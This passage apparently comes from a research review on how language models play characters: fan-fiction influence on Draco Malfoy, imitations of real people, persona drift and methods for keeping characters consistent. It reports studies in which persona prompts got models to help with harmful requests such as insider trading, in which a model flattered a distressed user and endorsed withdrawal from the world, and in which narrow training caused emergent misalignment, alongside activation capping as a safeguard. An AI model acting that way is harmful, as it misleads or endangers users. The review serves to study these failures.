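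Competence is harder to interpret. Fans often make Draco gifted at Potions, but a chatbot's Draco might answer a chemistry question expertly because the model was trained on chemistry texts. A better sign of fan influence would be a talent that fans give him but not his classmates. If the chatbot made every Hogwarts pupil brilliant at Potions, that training would be the more likely reason.

Romance has a similar problem, because a chatbot may flirt to please the user. Researchers could instead compare how a model portrays the same character in different pairings. Kang found that fan stories portray Draco as weaker and more submissive with Harry than with Hermione. If a model showed the same difference, general softening would not explain it. But the model might also have learned it from stereotypes about gay men elsewhere in its training text, so the comparison would need to include other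 male couples who have no fandom.

### How the two causes could combine

The model could learn a gentle Draco from fan stories, and safety training could make it more likely to portray that version. Alternatively, safety training could soften Rowling's Draco directly. Either process would make him more remorseful, but only the first should also give him harmless traits from fan stories, such as leather trousers.

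Suppose, using invented figures, that a base model gives equal weight to the fan and canon versions of Draco. He shows remorse in 70% of fan scenes and 10% of canon scenes, and wears leather trousers in 20% of fan scenes and no canon scenes. Post-training could raise the fan version's weight to 80%, or it could leave the weights alone and raise remorse in the canon version to 46%. Either change would raise remorse from 40% to 58% of the model's scenes, but only the first would also make leather trousers more common, from 10% to 16%.

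| Model | Remorse | Leather trousers |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40% | 10% |
| Post-training favours the fan version | 58% | 16% |
| Post-training softens the canon version | 58% | 10% |

Only the trousers distinguish the two post-trained models. Detecting a rise from 10% to 16% would take roughly 500 replies from each. Jun and colleagues' stage-by-stage scores can't make this distinction, because they measure fidelity to a profile and combine known villains with invented ones.

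Safety training could also hide the influence of fans. If a model had learned a ruthless Draco from fan stories, post-training might soften him until he resembled Rowling's version or even a gentler one. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), changing what models read during pretraining led to differences in narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, most of which post-training then removed. Those were traits of the models themselves, not of characters they were playing, but the result gives some reason to expect a similar effect on characters and suggests looking for the darker fan traits in base models first.

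## Are real people distorted in the same way?

A chatbot playing a real person can get their opinions wrong even if nobody has written them down, whereas a fictional character may have no opinion to get wrong. Rowling never wrote what Draco Malfoy thinks of jazz, so no answer from a chatbot playing him would be incorrect, but someone could ask Tom Felton, who played him in the films, whether he likes it. Part of the record of a real person is usually in their own words, such as speeches, letters and interviews. Other people supply the rest through journalism, satire, memes, invented quotations and real-person fiction.

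Models do distort real people, but in the cases researchers have examined, fan writing is rarely the most likely cause. Stock phrases, party stereotypes and popular legend explain more of the distortion.

A person's own words are not a perfect reference either. Politicians use speechwriters, tell different audiences different things and change their minds. Researchers testing for distortion therefore have to specify which statements count and from what date.

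### How much fan fiction is about real people?

The Pudding's *Who Gets Shipped And Why?* (2024) estimates that stories about real people make up about 13% of the fan fiction posted to Archive of Our Own over 11 years. The estimate covers only pairings with more than 1,000 stories. Of the 20 most popular romantic pairings of real people, 16 come from bands.

The archive had close to 350,000 stories about the South Korean boy band BTS in 2024. At the archive's average of 6,400 words per story, that would be about 2.2 billion words, compared with 1.4 billion for Harry Potter stories. The BTS figure may be too high, because a count by pairing can include the same story twice. Even so, the members give most of their interviews in Korean, so fan stories could supply much of the English text that shows them talking in private.

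The Pudding gives no count for politicians, and a politician with a few hundred stories would fall below its threshold. Parliaments publish transcripts of their debates and newspapers report on politicians daily, so fan fiction is probably a tiny share of the text about most politicians, though nobody seems to have measured it. Stat Significant's *Unpacking the Rise of Fan Fiction* calls "Real Person Fiction" the archive's most popular subject, but that label groups pop stars with historical figures and ordinary people, so it reveals little about any one of them.

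According to The Pudding, 83% of these stories feature relationships that don't exist in real life. A model that learned about a singer mainly from fan stories could easily get his love life wrong, but no study covered here tested whether models make this mistake when asked to play a singer.

Models can easily invent such details without fan fiction, as one journalist found. In *Somehow, ChatGPT Wrote Lesbian Fanfiction About Me*, Valens describes asking ChatGPT for stories in which she dates video game characters and Lady Gaga. One story gave her a love of travel and new foods, although she travels little and has food allergies. ChatGPT also wrote a date for Lady Gaga and a man called Jonathan McFlattery, who was not a public figure. The invented details look like stock first-date material, and Valens had asked for romance.

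### Convincing imitations

*Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2024) tested imitations of guests on *Question Time*, a BBC programme on which the audience questions politicians and other public figures. According to 404 Media's *Scientists Asked AI to Impersonate 112 Public Figures*, the researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo each guest's Wikipedia biography and a question from the programme, and asked it for an answer of about 200 words in that person's manner.

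A representative sample of 948 people in the UK rated the imitations as more authentic than the real answers. The difference was moderate when participants saw one answer at a time and small when they saw both side by side. Participants gave real answers lower ratings when the researchers attributed them to the wrong guest, so they were not simply accepting every answer.

Participants judged that about half of the imitations differed in content from what the guest had actually said, and that only about a third were similar. The imitations that differed may still have been accurate, since a politician can answer one question in several ways and mean all of them. Herbold and colleagues did not compare the imitations with the guests' other speeches or their votes. An imitation's similarity to the real answer had almost no bearing on how authentic it seemed, which shows that human judges are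 a poor check on accuracy, even for people they have seen on television.

Votes provide a firmer check. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) had models play named members of the parliament and predict their votes. It reports a weighted F1 score of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect. The models often mentioned the member's party in their answers, and European parties usually vote together, so a model could score well by playing a typical member of the party. Votes against the party line would better test whether a model can simulate the individual. *Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress* (Helm and Chen, 2025) gave models the tweets of individual members of Congress and used the tweets the models generated to estimate how likely each member was to cross party lines.

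Models also misrepresent private people, who have no fans writing about them. *Who are you?* (2026) cites a study that built an imitation of each person from more than 500 of their survey answers. Across 164 outcomes, the imitations' responses had a correlation of 0.20 with the real people's, only modestly better than a model achieved with no information about the person.

Giving a model more information about a person can make its imitation less accurate. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) had models imitate social media users in political debates, and found that richer information about a user could lead the models to exaggerate some of the user's traits. The models caricatured both left-leaning and right-leaning users, but right-leaning users more.

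CoMPosT, a test described in *Shachi* (2025), distinguishes two ways an imitation can fail. Its individuation score measures whether the imitation differs from the model's default persona, and its exaggeration score measures how far the imitation amplifies the features expected of such a person on the topic. A bland imitation of a politician would fail on the first score and a ranting one on the second. The test was designed for types of people, but researchers could adapt it to a named politician by using real speeches as the baseline.

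Some invented opinions make real people resemble the softened villains of fiction. The Washington Post reported on Historical Figures Chat, an app built on GPT-3, in which a simulated Heinrich Himmler said he had "come to regret the terrible acts" committed in his name. In a secret speech in 1943, the real Himmler, who directed the SS during the Holocaust, praised his men for carrying out the killings. There is no reason to blame fan writing for the app's version, since a model that tends to make characters apologetic would produce the same line.

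### When the legend is better known than the person

Alexander Hamilton, the first US Treasury secretary, is the subject of a popular 2015 musical by Lin-Manuel Miranda. In the talk *The Miranda Hypothesis*, data scientist Thomas (2026) argues that models play the musical's Hamilton instead of the historical one. When Thomas asked a model playing Hamilton about slavery, it described a lifelong opponent who belonged to the New York Manumission Society. Hamilton did belong to it, but the model didn't mention that he also handled transactions involving enslaved people for his in-laws and clients, or that historians disagree about his record.

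Thomas explains the result with a version of the mixture described earlier, in which text about the musical outweighs Hamilton's own writing. The talk compares the musical's vast following with the *Federalist Papers*, essays by Hamilton and two others that total about 175,000 words. That comparison understates the historical record, since Hamilton's collected papers fill 27 volumes. Thomas also suggests that people who rate a model's answers may prefer the musical's Hamilton, so post-training would reinforce that version. Neither part of this explanation has been tested.

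Miranda based the musical on Ron Chernow's 2004 biography, which also presents Hamilton as a committed abolitionist, so a model might have learned this picture from the biography, its reviews or school lessons instead. It might also make any historical figure sound more enlightened. Researchers could ask the same question of a model playing John Jay, who led the Manumission Society while owning slaves but isn't the subject of a hit musical. If the model also portrayed Jay as an uncomplicated abolitionist, the musical would be a less likely explanation for its portrayal of Hamilton.

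Fan fiction may contribute something, since The Pudding lists *Hamilton* among the 50 largest fandoms on Archive of Our Own. But those stories start from the musical, so at most they repeat and alter a legend that was already popular. Harder makes a wider complaint in *(A)I CAN’T SEE HER*, that chatbots of historical figures flatten complexity and reinforce dominant narratives. This complaint is also about popular history, of which fan writing is a small part.

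### Does a model playing Darwin treat his errors as true?

A model playing Charles Darwin may state that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether, as many Victorians believed. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) investigates whether such role-play changes only the model's words or also what it internally represents as true.

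The researchers used 15 personas, ten of historical figures and five of general types of people from various periods. For each persona, they collected false statements the person would probably have believed and others on similar topics that the person would have rejected. They then used a truth probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity to score how true the model represents a statement to be. On their scale, the model's average score is 0 for false statements and 1 for true ones.

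Telling a model to be Darwin, or giving it facts about his life, changed what it said but had little effect on the probe's scores. The researchers also compared three kinds of further training:

- In ordinary fine-tuning, the model learned from 300 sample answers in the person's voice.
- In character training, it learned from a written description of the person's outlook to prefer in-character answers, and then from descriptions of itself as that person.
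- For comparison, other models learned from bad medical advice, which causes emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples.

The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B. The first two rows are about the person's false beliefs. In the last row, the probe result is for falsehoods about historical atrocities, and the other two results cover a wider range of false statements.

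| Training | Rise in truth score | Stood by the claim when challenged | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

When mildly challenged with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree," the model trained on sample answers usually gave way, often while still speaking as the character. It stood by true statements 65% of the time, so it wasn't simply agreeing with every objection. Giving way is itself a distortion, because the real Darwin would not have abandoned a belief just because a modern reader doubted it. A test that stopped after the first answer would have missed this. CHARM found a related failure, in which models playing historical characters answered from modern knowledge.

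The probe may not measure belief. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that it could track how plausible or likely a statement is. Their figures give some reason to suspect this, since the person's false beliefs already scored about 0.38 before training on sample answers and rose only to 0.43 after it. The model did defend higher-scoring statements more often, but the relationship was weak.

The personas also came largely from other models. Claude wrote both the statements each person supposedly believed and the 300 sample answers, so the study's Darwin is partly Claude's idea of Darwin. The study shows how deeply a role can affect a model, but not how accurate the role is or what would happen if the model were trained on Darwin's own letters.

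### Lincoln as a model for an assistant

Some people want to use a real person's record to give the Assistant a better character. In the 2025 essay *the void*, nostalgebraist argued that developers had written the Assistant as a thin and incoherent character. In the discussion that followed, one reader proposed basing the Assistant on a real person, such as Abraham Lincoln. During training, a model would judge which of two replies was more consistent with everything Lincoln wrote, giving much less weight to what others wrote about him.

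The argument is that a single coherent mind produced Lincoln's writings, whereas an invented character may not be coherent. Developers could also compare the two, and if an invented character had problems that the Lincoln model lacked, they could suspect that they had written the character badly. The reader did not see this as a long-term solution, partly because it would be dishonest not to tell the model that it was an AI. The reader also had not checked whether Lincoln wrote enough.

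Lincoln's collected works fill eight volumes, so a lack of text may not be the main problem. Legend is a more serious one. At the 1992 Republican convention, for example, Ronald Reagan quoted Lincoln as saying that "you cannot strengthen the weak by weakening the strong", a line that the clergyman William Boetcker wrote decades after Lincoln's death. A judging model that relied on memory might reward a reply for echoing that line. Giving the judge Lincoln's dated writings would help, and the proposal rightly puts them first. But Lincoln wrote nothing about most of what people ask a chatbot, such as questions about spreadsheets or antidepressants, so the judge would have to guess what he would say, and the legend could influence the guess.

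Biographies can't safely fill the gaps. *Cognitively-Inspired Episodic Memory Architectures for Accurate and Efficient Character AI* (2025) built a Vincent van Gogh character from his letters and a well-regarded biography, but cautions that the biography interprets the evidence. The paper did not systematically check the character's factual accuracy.

Lincoln's own writings are also inconsistent with one another. In 1858 he opposed slavery but rejected citizenship for Black Americans. In 1860 he promised not to interfere with slavery where it existed, and by 1863 he had issued the Emancipation Proclamation. A coherent person can change his mind, but a judge looking for consistency with all of these texts at once might reward a portrayal that doesn't match Lincoln at any point in his life.

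Thomas gives an example of this blending. A model playing the Lincoln of 1847 was asked when a president may go to war without Congress. It defended the president's power to act in emergencies and said that history had vindicated those who preserved the Union. In 1847 Lincoln was a congressman, and the Civil War was 14 years away. In a letter of February 1848, he argued that the Constitution gave Congress the power to declare war so that no one man could take the country to war. This is only one reply, and Thomas chose it to make a point.

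Thomas plans a fuller test with Lincolns from four periods. Each would answer five questions in three conditions: with only a date, with Lincoln's writings from the period, and with a modern biography. A historian would score the 60 answers without knowing the condition. Thomas predicts that the period writings will produce the fewest anachronisms and that the biography will produce a coherent but misleading Lincoln. He reported no results in the talk. Each combination of period and condition would have five answers, so only large differences would be convincing.

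Removing later text from the training data would exclude Reagan's speech and Steven Spielberg's film about Lincoln, but it would not isolate Lincoln's mind, because other people wrote about him while he was alive, some of them to get him elected. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) used a model trained on text up to 1930, and treats such models as extensions of what people wrote and preserved, not as people from the period. *Chronologic* (2026) questions more generally whether modelling texts produces a model of the minds behind them. This undercuts the proposal's main argument, because a model may imitate a coherent author incoherently.

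If the imitation did work, the model could also learn Lincoln's errors. Sturgeon and colleagues tested character training similar to the proposed method, and it made Llama deny modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than before. An assistant trained to be Lincoln might therefore give the medical advice of 1865. Developers could tell it to keep Lincoln's honesty and discard his medical beliefs and his views on race, but they would then be inventing a character again.

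## Why does a played character drift, and what keeps it close to its source?

A played character drifts when it changes during a conversation in ways the story does not call for. A chatbot that starts out as a convincing Draco Malfoy can drift in at least three directions. He may turn into the Assistant and begin offering balanced advice in numbered lists. He may turn into a more familiar version of himself, such as the fans' Draco in leather trousers. Or he may turn into whatever the user seems to want, becoming romantic if the user flirts or brutish if the user picks fights.

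Of the three kinds of drift, only drift towards a familiar version would be fan influence, and only if that version came from fan writing. The three are easy to confuse because any of them can make Draco kinder. Researchers have measured drift towards the Assistant much better than the other two.

### Finding the Assistant among other characters

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's internal activity as it plays 275 different roles, including editor, jester, oracle and ghost. The study used three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

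Lu and colleagues gave the model five prompts for each role, each telling it to play that role. After each prompt, the model answered the same 240 questions, such as how it viewed people who take credit for others' work, which made 1,200 replies per role. A judging model picked out the replies in which the model actually played the role. Lu and colleagues then averaged the model's internal activity over those replies to get a long list of numbers, or vector, for each role.

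They next used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these vectors differed most. In all three models, the leading direction had fanciful characters such as bards and ghosts at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. When the models answered the questions as themselves, their activity fell within 3% of the full range from the consultants' end. On the other main directions, it fell much nearer the middle.

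The leading direction therefore seems to measure how much the model is acting as the Assistant. Lu and colleagues also calculated a direction for this more simply, by subtracting the average vector for all the roles from the average for the default Assistant. They call the result the Assistant Axis, and it points in much the same direction as the leading one.

Activation steering showed that the axis affects behaviour. When told it was a debugger and asked its name, Qwen normally said it was Qwen. When the researchers pushed its activity away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger pushes often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

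*Many Are My Names* (2026) found a related pattern in a group of internal features linked to narrative. On average, 76% of these features' activity occurred when the model was writing stories and 19% when it was role-playing. Nearly all of them were barely active when it spoke as the Assistant. The paper suggests that a model may use some of the same machinery to play a role as to write a story. If so, what a model has learned from stories about Draco could affect how it plays him in a chat, although the paper did not test this.

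The axis measures how far a model is from the Assistant but not which character it has become, which limits its use for studying fan influence. Lu and colleagues found that an angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant. If the same is true of Rowling's Draco and the fans' Draco, a model could switch from one to the other without moving along the axis.

### Which conversations move a model

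Lu and colleagues studied how models drift during a conversation by having other language models play users. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to the Assistant persona when users wanted help with coding or writing, but moved away from it when users talked about emotional problems, as in therapy, or pressed the model about its nature.

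The user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the change from one reply to the next. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on its previous position. On this account, a model in a therapy-like chat drifts largely because the user's messages become more emotional.

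*The Assistant Axis* is mainly about the Assistant turning into other characters, but one of its case studies shows the reverse, which is the problem for a user who wants Draco. Qwen was playing an information broker who helped people with insider trading. Questions about the broker's background moved Qwen further from the Assistant, while requests for explanations brought it back. Qwen had consistently given unethical information earlier in the conversation, but when the user asked about getting a fake passport, it refused in half of the reruns. By the same logic, asking Draco about his childhood should help keep him in character, and asking him to explain a chemistry problem should bring out the Assistant.

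A small experiment in *Where is the Mind?* (2026) suggests that a persona is active only while the model is writing. The paper replayed one of Lu and colleagues' conversations with Qwen and kept the model near the Assistant only while it wrote its replies. This hardly changed the model's position on the axis while it read the user's messages. The persona may return each time because the model picks up traces of its earlier replies. The experiment covered only one conversation.

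### Limiting the movement

Lu and colleagues also tested a way to keep a model near the Assistant, which they call activation capping. At each step, the program measures the model's position on the axis. If the position has fallen below a chosen minimum, the program raises it to the minimum, and otherwise it changes nothing:

new activity = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's current activity, v is the axis, h·v is the position along it, and τ is the minimum. If the minimum is 5, the formula adds 2 when the position is 3 and nothing when it is 7.

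The researchers set the minimum at roughly the Assistant's usual position and applied it in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They then tried 1,100 prompts that told the model to play someone willing to help with a harmful request. Without capping, these prompts worked 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% and did not lower overall performance on four tests of general ability. Anthropic gives the reduction as "roughly 50%" in its summary of the research.

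The capping results are good evidence that movement along the axis contributes to harmful behaviour, at least in these two models, neither of which was among the most capable at the time. But capping would be a poor way to keep Draco in character. The capped Qwen still agreed to play the broker, but it refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. A capped model playing Draco might likewise keep his name and sneer while giving Harry sensible advice. Reversing the method to stop the model from getting too close to the Assistant might help with this kind of drift, but would also weaken a safeguard.

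### Characters in long conversations

The clearest measurements of named characters come from Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?* They had seven models play eight fictional characters, including Gaston from *Beauty and the Beast*, the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, in conversations of more than 100 rounds. The user either interviewed the character or asked for ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe or a plan for a trip to Lyon.

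The researchers cut each conversation off at ten points, from beginning to end, and asked the same test questions at each point. The characters' knowledge, style and consistency all declined, and declined more when the user had been asking for help. On a personality test, the models' answers moved away from the characters' expected traits and towards the answers they gave when playing no character. By the end, 41% fewer word patterns distinguished a character's replies from the default model's.

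This is strong evidence of drift towards the Assistant. It also shows that earlier messages matter as well as the latest one, because the test questions were the same however long the conversation had been. Larger models drifted less, but even the largest drifted. The conversations fit within every model's context window. But conversations this long are rare. Luz de Araujo and colleagues note that theirs were longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat.

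Drift can start much sooner. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Kenneth Li and colleagues in which Llama 2 70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to a copy of itself. One proposed cause is that the model pays less attention to the opening instructions as the conversation gets longer.

Recent models also drift. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Four judging models scored the student's symptoms from 0 to 54 after every four turns. With no intervention, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 over 28 turns. Some of this drop may not be drift. A real student who has already described a bad morning might talk about something else, and the judges saw only the latest four turns.

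### When the description disappears

Sometimes a character fades because the software stops sending its description to the model. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, investigated an AI agent named Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5. After a series of automatic checks, the agent began to refer to Paul as someone else. Fraile Navarro first suspected that the repetitive checks had worn the persona away, but could not reproduce the fault in 46 attempts with the description in place.

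The real cause was that the software sent Paul's description only at the start of a session. When Fraile Navarro reproduced this, the persona failed in 37 of 40 sessions, compared with none of the 20 in which the software sent the description every turn. Restoring the description brought Paul back in all ten sessions where this was tried. A rich conversation with a person could also sustain the persona for a while. When the last exchange before the description disappeared was a conversation of this kind, none of 20 sessions lost the persona on the next turn.

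The fault could be hard to see because some agents resumed normal conversation after the user objected. But when asked who was speaking, only 1 of the 18 agents without the description answered as Paul, compared with all 17 that still had it. A long role-play could go wrong in the same way on a site that drops the character's description. Draco might continue the scene fluently even though the model had gone back to being the Assistant.

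### An invented example of drift towards the fan version

The mixture formula shows how a conversation could move Draco towards the fan version without anyone asking for it. The figures continue the earlier invented example, where the training text favours the fan version by 9 to 1 but a passage pasted from the novels has cut the chance of remorse to about 19%.

Now suppose that each of the user's next five messages is slightly more typical of fan stories than of the novels, and so multiplies the odds of the fan version by 1.5. For example, the user, writing as Harry, might ask whether Draco has been sleeping badly.

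| Messages so far | Weight of the fan version | Chance of remorse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 19% |
| 1 | 21% | 23% |
| 2 | 29% | 27% |
| 3 | 38% | 33% |
| 4 | 48% | 39% |
| 5 | 58% | 45% |

Five weak hints have reversed much of the effect of one strong passage. If the model then writes a remorseful scene, that scene becomes a clue too, and the chance of remorse in the next scene rises to 64%, about what it was with only Draco's name. A second, equally strong passage from the novels would instead reduce the chance from 45% to about 12%. These figures are only an illustration, because real messages are not independent clues of equal strength. Bigelow and colleagues found that later examples in a prompt counted for less than earlier ones.

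No study covered here has measured this kind of drift. Jun and colleagues found that known characters got worse in longer scenes while invented ones did not, which is compatible with it. *Task Matters* (2025) offers more general evidence that stored knowledge can compete with a prompt. It found that models performed worse when a document contradicted what they had learned, because they still relied partly on memory, and that they relied on memory more when the document was less plausible. A model trained mostly on stories about a gentle Draco might treat a cruel one as less plausible, but this is a guess.

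*STAGE* (2026) is the closest test of how much a familiar name affects a model's portrayal of a character. It gave models characters from 151 film screenplays, then repeated the test with the names of people and places changed. Changing the names shifted character fidelity only slightly and left consistency over several turns broadly stable. However, the models had a description and memories to work from, and they could still have recognised a famous plot.

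### Giving users what they seem to want

In the invented example, the user's messages could also influence the model in a simpler way. A user who keeps asking kindly about Draco's health clearly hopes for a kind reply, and a model trained to please people may give one even if it has never read a fan story.

*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) cites two studies of models yielding over time, though both concern opinions rather than fictional characters. Anthropic found that Claude's agreement with users' beliefs grew over many turns in long conversations. Ranaldi and Freitas (2025) used sustained pressure to move models towards chosen opinions.

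One of Lu and colleagues' case studies is nearer to role-play. A simulated user in distress became attached to Llama, which responded cautiously at first but later wrote that it had never met anyone like the user. It eventually endorsed the user's wish to withdraw from the world. This case shows that a model can move away from the Assistant and towards the user's wishes at the same time.

Researchers could separate the effect of the user's wishes from that of a familiar fan version by scripting the user's messages. These would be neutral in one set of conversations, and in another they would invite kindness but never mention clothes. If Draco became kinder only when invited, he would probably be following the user. If he also started wearing leather trousers more often than a decoy garment, the invitation would have brought out the fan version as well.

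### A short description or the whole story

A short description is the easiest way to keep a character close to its source, but it leaves the model a lot to fill in. One writer tried this with a character from a story in progress. The 300-word description mentioned that the woman was half French, and in her first reply she began talking about wine and cheese for no reason. The writer then put the full text of the story in the prompt, which worked much better, even for situations far removed from the plot.

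The comparison was informal, with one character and no scores, and the person judging the results had also invented the character. But it is plausible that a model falls back on a stereotype when it has too little information about a character. The writer also suggests that short descriptions work better on Character.AI because models already know the famous characters there, mainly from fan fiction. Nobody has tested the claim about fan fiction, but if it is right, a short description of Draco would work by drawing on the same material that might distort him.

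*STAGE* makes a similar comparison. It tested models given a short character card alone, the card with all the character's memories up to that point in the film, or the card with the five memories that best matched the question. A judging model rated the replies from 1 to 5 for fidelity to the character and for accurate use of what had happened to the character.

| Model and material | Character fidelity | Accurate use of memories |
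|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, card only | 4.76 | 1.82 |
| GPT-5.5, all memories | 4.88 | 4.96 |
| GPT-5.5, five memories | 4.97 | 4.44 |
| Qwen3-8B, card only | 4.33 | 1.58 |
| Qwen3-8B, all memories | 4.51 | 3.85 |
| Qwen3-8B, five memories | 4.69 | 3.45 |

With only a card, the models sounded like the character but got the character's past wrong, since the card did not contain it. Supplying everything made them most accurate, but supplying five well-chosen memories made them sound slightly more like the character, perhaps because they had less irrelevant material to process. All eight models in the test showed this pattern.

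The whole source is often too long to include in a prompt. In most models, a word averages slightly more than one token, so Rowling's million-word series would not fit into the million-token limit of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the largest limit among the models that Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested. Even when a book fits, processing such a long prompt takes time and costs money.

The full text also contains things the character does not know. In the sixth novel, Draco has no idea that Dumbledore has asked Snape to kill him, but a model with the whole series in its prompt might write a Draco who mentions it. Zhang found that such leaks affect actions as well as speech, with characters searching for hidden objects in places they had no reason to look. Having the model reason before it answered rarely helped.

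### Retrieved passages

Retrieval avoids the length problem by searching the source for passages related to the user's message and adding only those to the prompt. However, ordinary retrieval selects passages by relevance, regardless of which characters know the information in them.

*Staying In Character* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 4,386 multiple-choice questions about characters in eight novels. Some questions were about things the character could know at that point in the story. Others were about things the character could not know, and the right answer was to decline. All the methods used GPT-5 mini.

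| Method | Correct when the character could know | Declined when the character could not |
|---|---|---|
| Character profile, no retrieval | 36% | 38% |
| Ordinary retrieval | 64% | 10% |
| Retrieval limited to the character's knowledge | 68% | 81% |

Ordinary retrieval nearly doubled the share of questions the character answered correctly but made it much worse at declining questions it shouldn't be able to answer. The third method, which Tang and colleagues call ReverieMem, stores each character's own memories of scenes and labels every fact with the characters who could know it. When they kept the same facts but let every character use all of them, correct refusals fell from 81% to 50%.

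The test favours ReverieMem somewhat, because the same kind of label limits what it retrieves and determines which answers are correct. ReverieMem also used 7% more tokens per reply and took 12% longer than a simpler version, and someone first had to divide the novels into scenes and check the labels against the text.

The choice of texts to search also matters. *Dynamic Context Adaptation for Consistent Role-Playing Agents with Retrieval-Augmented Generations* (2025) reports that role-playing models overuse irrelevant passages, and that web search results can make a character less consistent. For Draco, a web search could make fan influence worse, since it might return a fan story or an essay defending him. Searching only the novels would at least keep such texts out of the prompt.

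### An account of how the character changes

Passages from the source can also come from the wrong part of the story. Rowling's Draco is a boastful bully in the early novels, but near the end of the sixth he lowers his wand instead of killing Dumbledore. A chatbot that gives the eleven-year-old Draco this hesitation may have mixed up two stages of canon rather than borrowed from fans.

*ArcANE* tests whether models can distinguish such stages. Its dataset contains 570 "character arcs" for 87 characters in 19 novels. An arc follows one aspect of a character through the story and divides it into phases, each with a chapter range, a description and key events. In one of Harry's arcs, he goes from wanting to punish wrongdoers to forgiving them.

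The dataset also has 4,854 probes that each put the same question to a character at every phase of an arc. For example, a former bully contacts Harry after ten years and asks for help. Harry should refuse in the early phase, hesitate in the later one, and accept in the last. The probes use scenes from the novel, new scenes set in its world, or scenes that move the character to another time and place.

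The main experiment used 1,754 probes from five novels, including the Harry Potter series, and compared six kinds of information. A judging model scored the replies from 1 to 100. Two ways of presenting the story, LifeChoice and TimeChara, come from earlier studies.

| Information in the prompt | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Name and chapter only | 52.4 | 43.7 |
| Summaries of the last five chapters | 57.2 | 45.6 |
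| Six retrieved passages | 56.7 | 47.2 |
| LifeChoice format | 57.7 | 47.4 |
| TimeChara format | 52.1 | 44.4 |
| Arc up to the current chapter | 62.4 | 50.1 |

The arc worked best in all six models, beating the next best option by 2.2 to 8.4 points. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the advantage was only 0.5 points in scenes from the novel, where retrieval can find the actual passage, but it grew to 5.2 points in new scenes and 7.7 points outside the novel's world. This matters for role-play, since users mostly want scenes the author never wrote. The arc also helped with two little-read Victorian novels, so the gain did not depend on a famous book.

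Notes about 40 times shorter than the full arc, giving only each arc's name and a label for the current phase, worked nearly as well for two of the three models tested with them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-32B scored within 2.6 points of their results with the full arc on every measure. Qwen did not benefit from another character's arc, so the content mattered, not just the format. A user could therefore get much of the gain from a line stating that Draco is in his second year, proud of his family and untroubled by cruelty.

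Writing a good arc takes the most work. A model has to process the whole novel, and for the five test novels three people also checked the results, accepting 205 of 223 proposed arcs. An arc is also one interpretation. Readers may disagree about whether Draco lowers his wand out of conscience or fear, and an arc written by someone who prefers the fans' Draco could put that version into the prompt. The scores may also overstate how well the method works, because the same pipeline wrote the arcs and the reference answers.

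*ArcANE* did not test long conversations or the influence of users, so it shows how to start a character off well but not whether the character will drift later.

### Repeating and correcting

Leins and colleagues tested ways to slow drift during a conversation. Repeating the full description of the student slowed the later decline in symptoms by 35% to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder slowed it by 22% to 27%. It made no overall difference whether the reminders came at fixed times or only after the student had drifted.

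Specific corrections worked much better. A second model compared the student's recent behaviour with the first few turns and wrote instructions about what was missing. This slowed the decline by 87%, though the average score still fell from 26.6 to 18.9. The comparison somewhat favours this method, because the second model received ratings on the same symptom scale that the researchers used to measure success. The method also needs extra models to monitor the conversation, whereas repeating a description requires only additional text.

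For Draco, the choice of standard would matter more than the timing. Leins and colleagues judged the rest of the conversation against the student's behaviour in the first four turns. If a chatbot started with the fans' Draco, the same method would keep correcting him back to the fan version, so the second model would need a standard taken from the novels.

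## Can a named character be used to make a model behave well?

A developer who wants a chatbot to be fair, brave and patient could write pages of rules about what those words require, or could tell it to act like Atticus Finch, the lawyer in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. The second instruction is shorter and covers situations that nobody thought to write a rule for, but it depends on the model having learned the same version of Atticus that the developer has in mind.

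Experiments show that giving a model a social role, such as "mother", can make its replies much safer. There is less evidence about naming an individual. Most of it concerns whether the name changes the model's behaviour, which is easier to show than whether the model has the right character.

### What a name adds to a list of rules

Zhou, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment* that a list of rules always leaves something out and doesn't tell the model when a rule applies. A rule against harassment, for example, doesn't settle whether an insult between old friends counts. A role can help with both problems because it suggests both values and a way of reading a situation. The word "mother" suggests the value of care, and it also suggests noticing when a child needs protection.

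In their notation, a model with a fixed list of values v answers a request x with probability P(y | x, v), where y is the answer. With a role r, this becomes:

P(y | x, r) = P(y | x, v_r, c_r)

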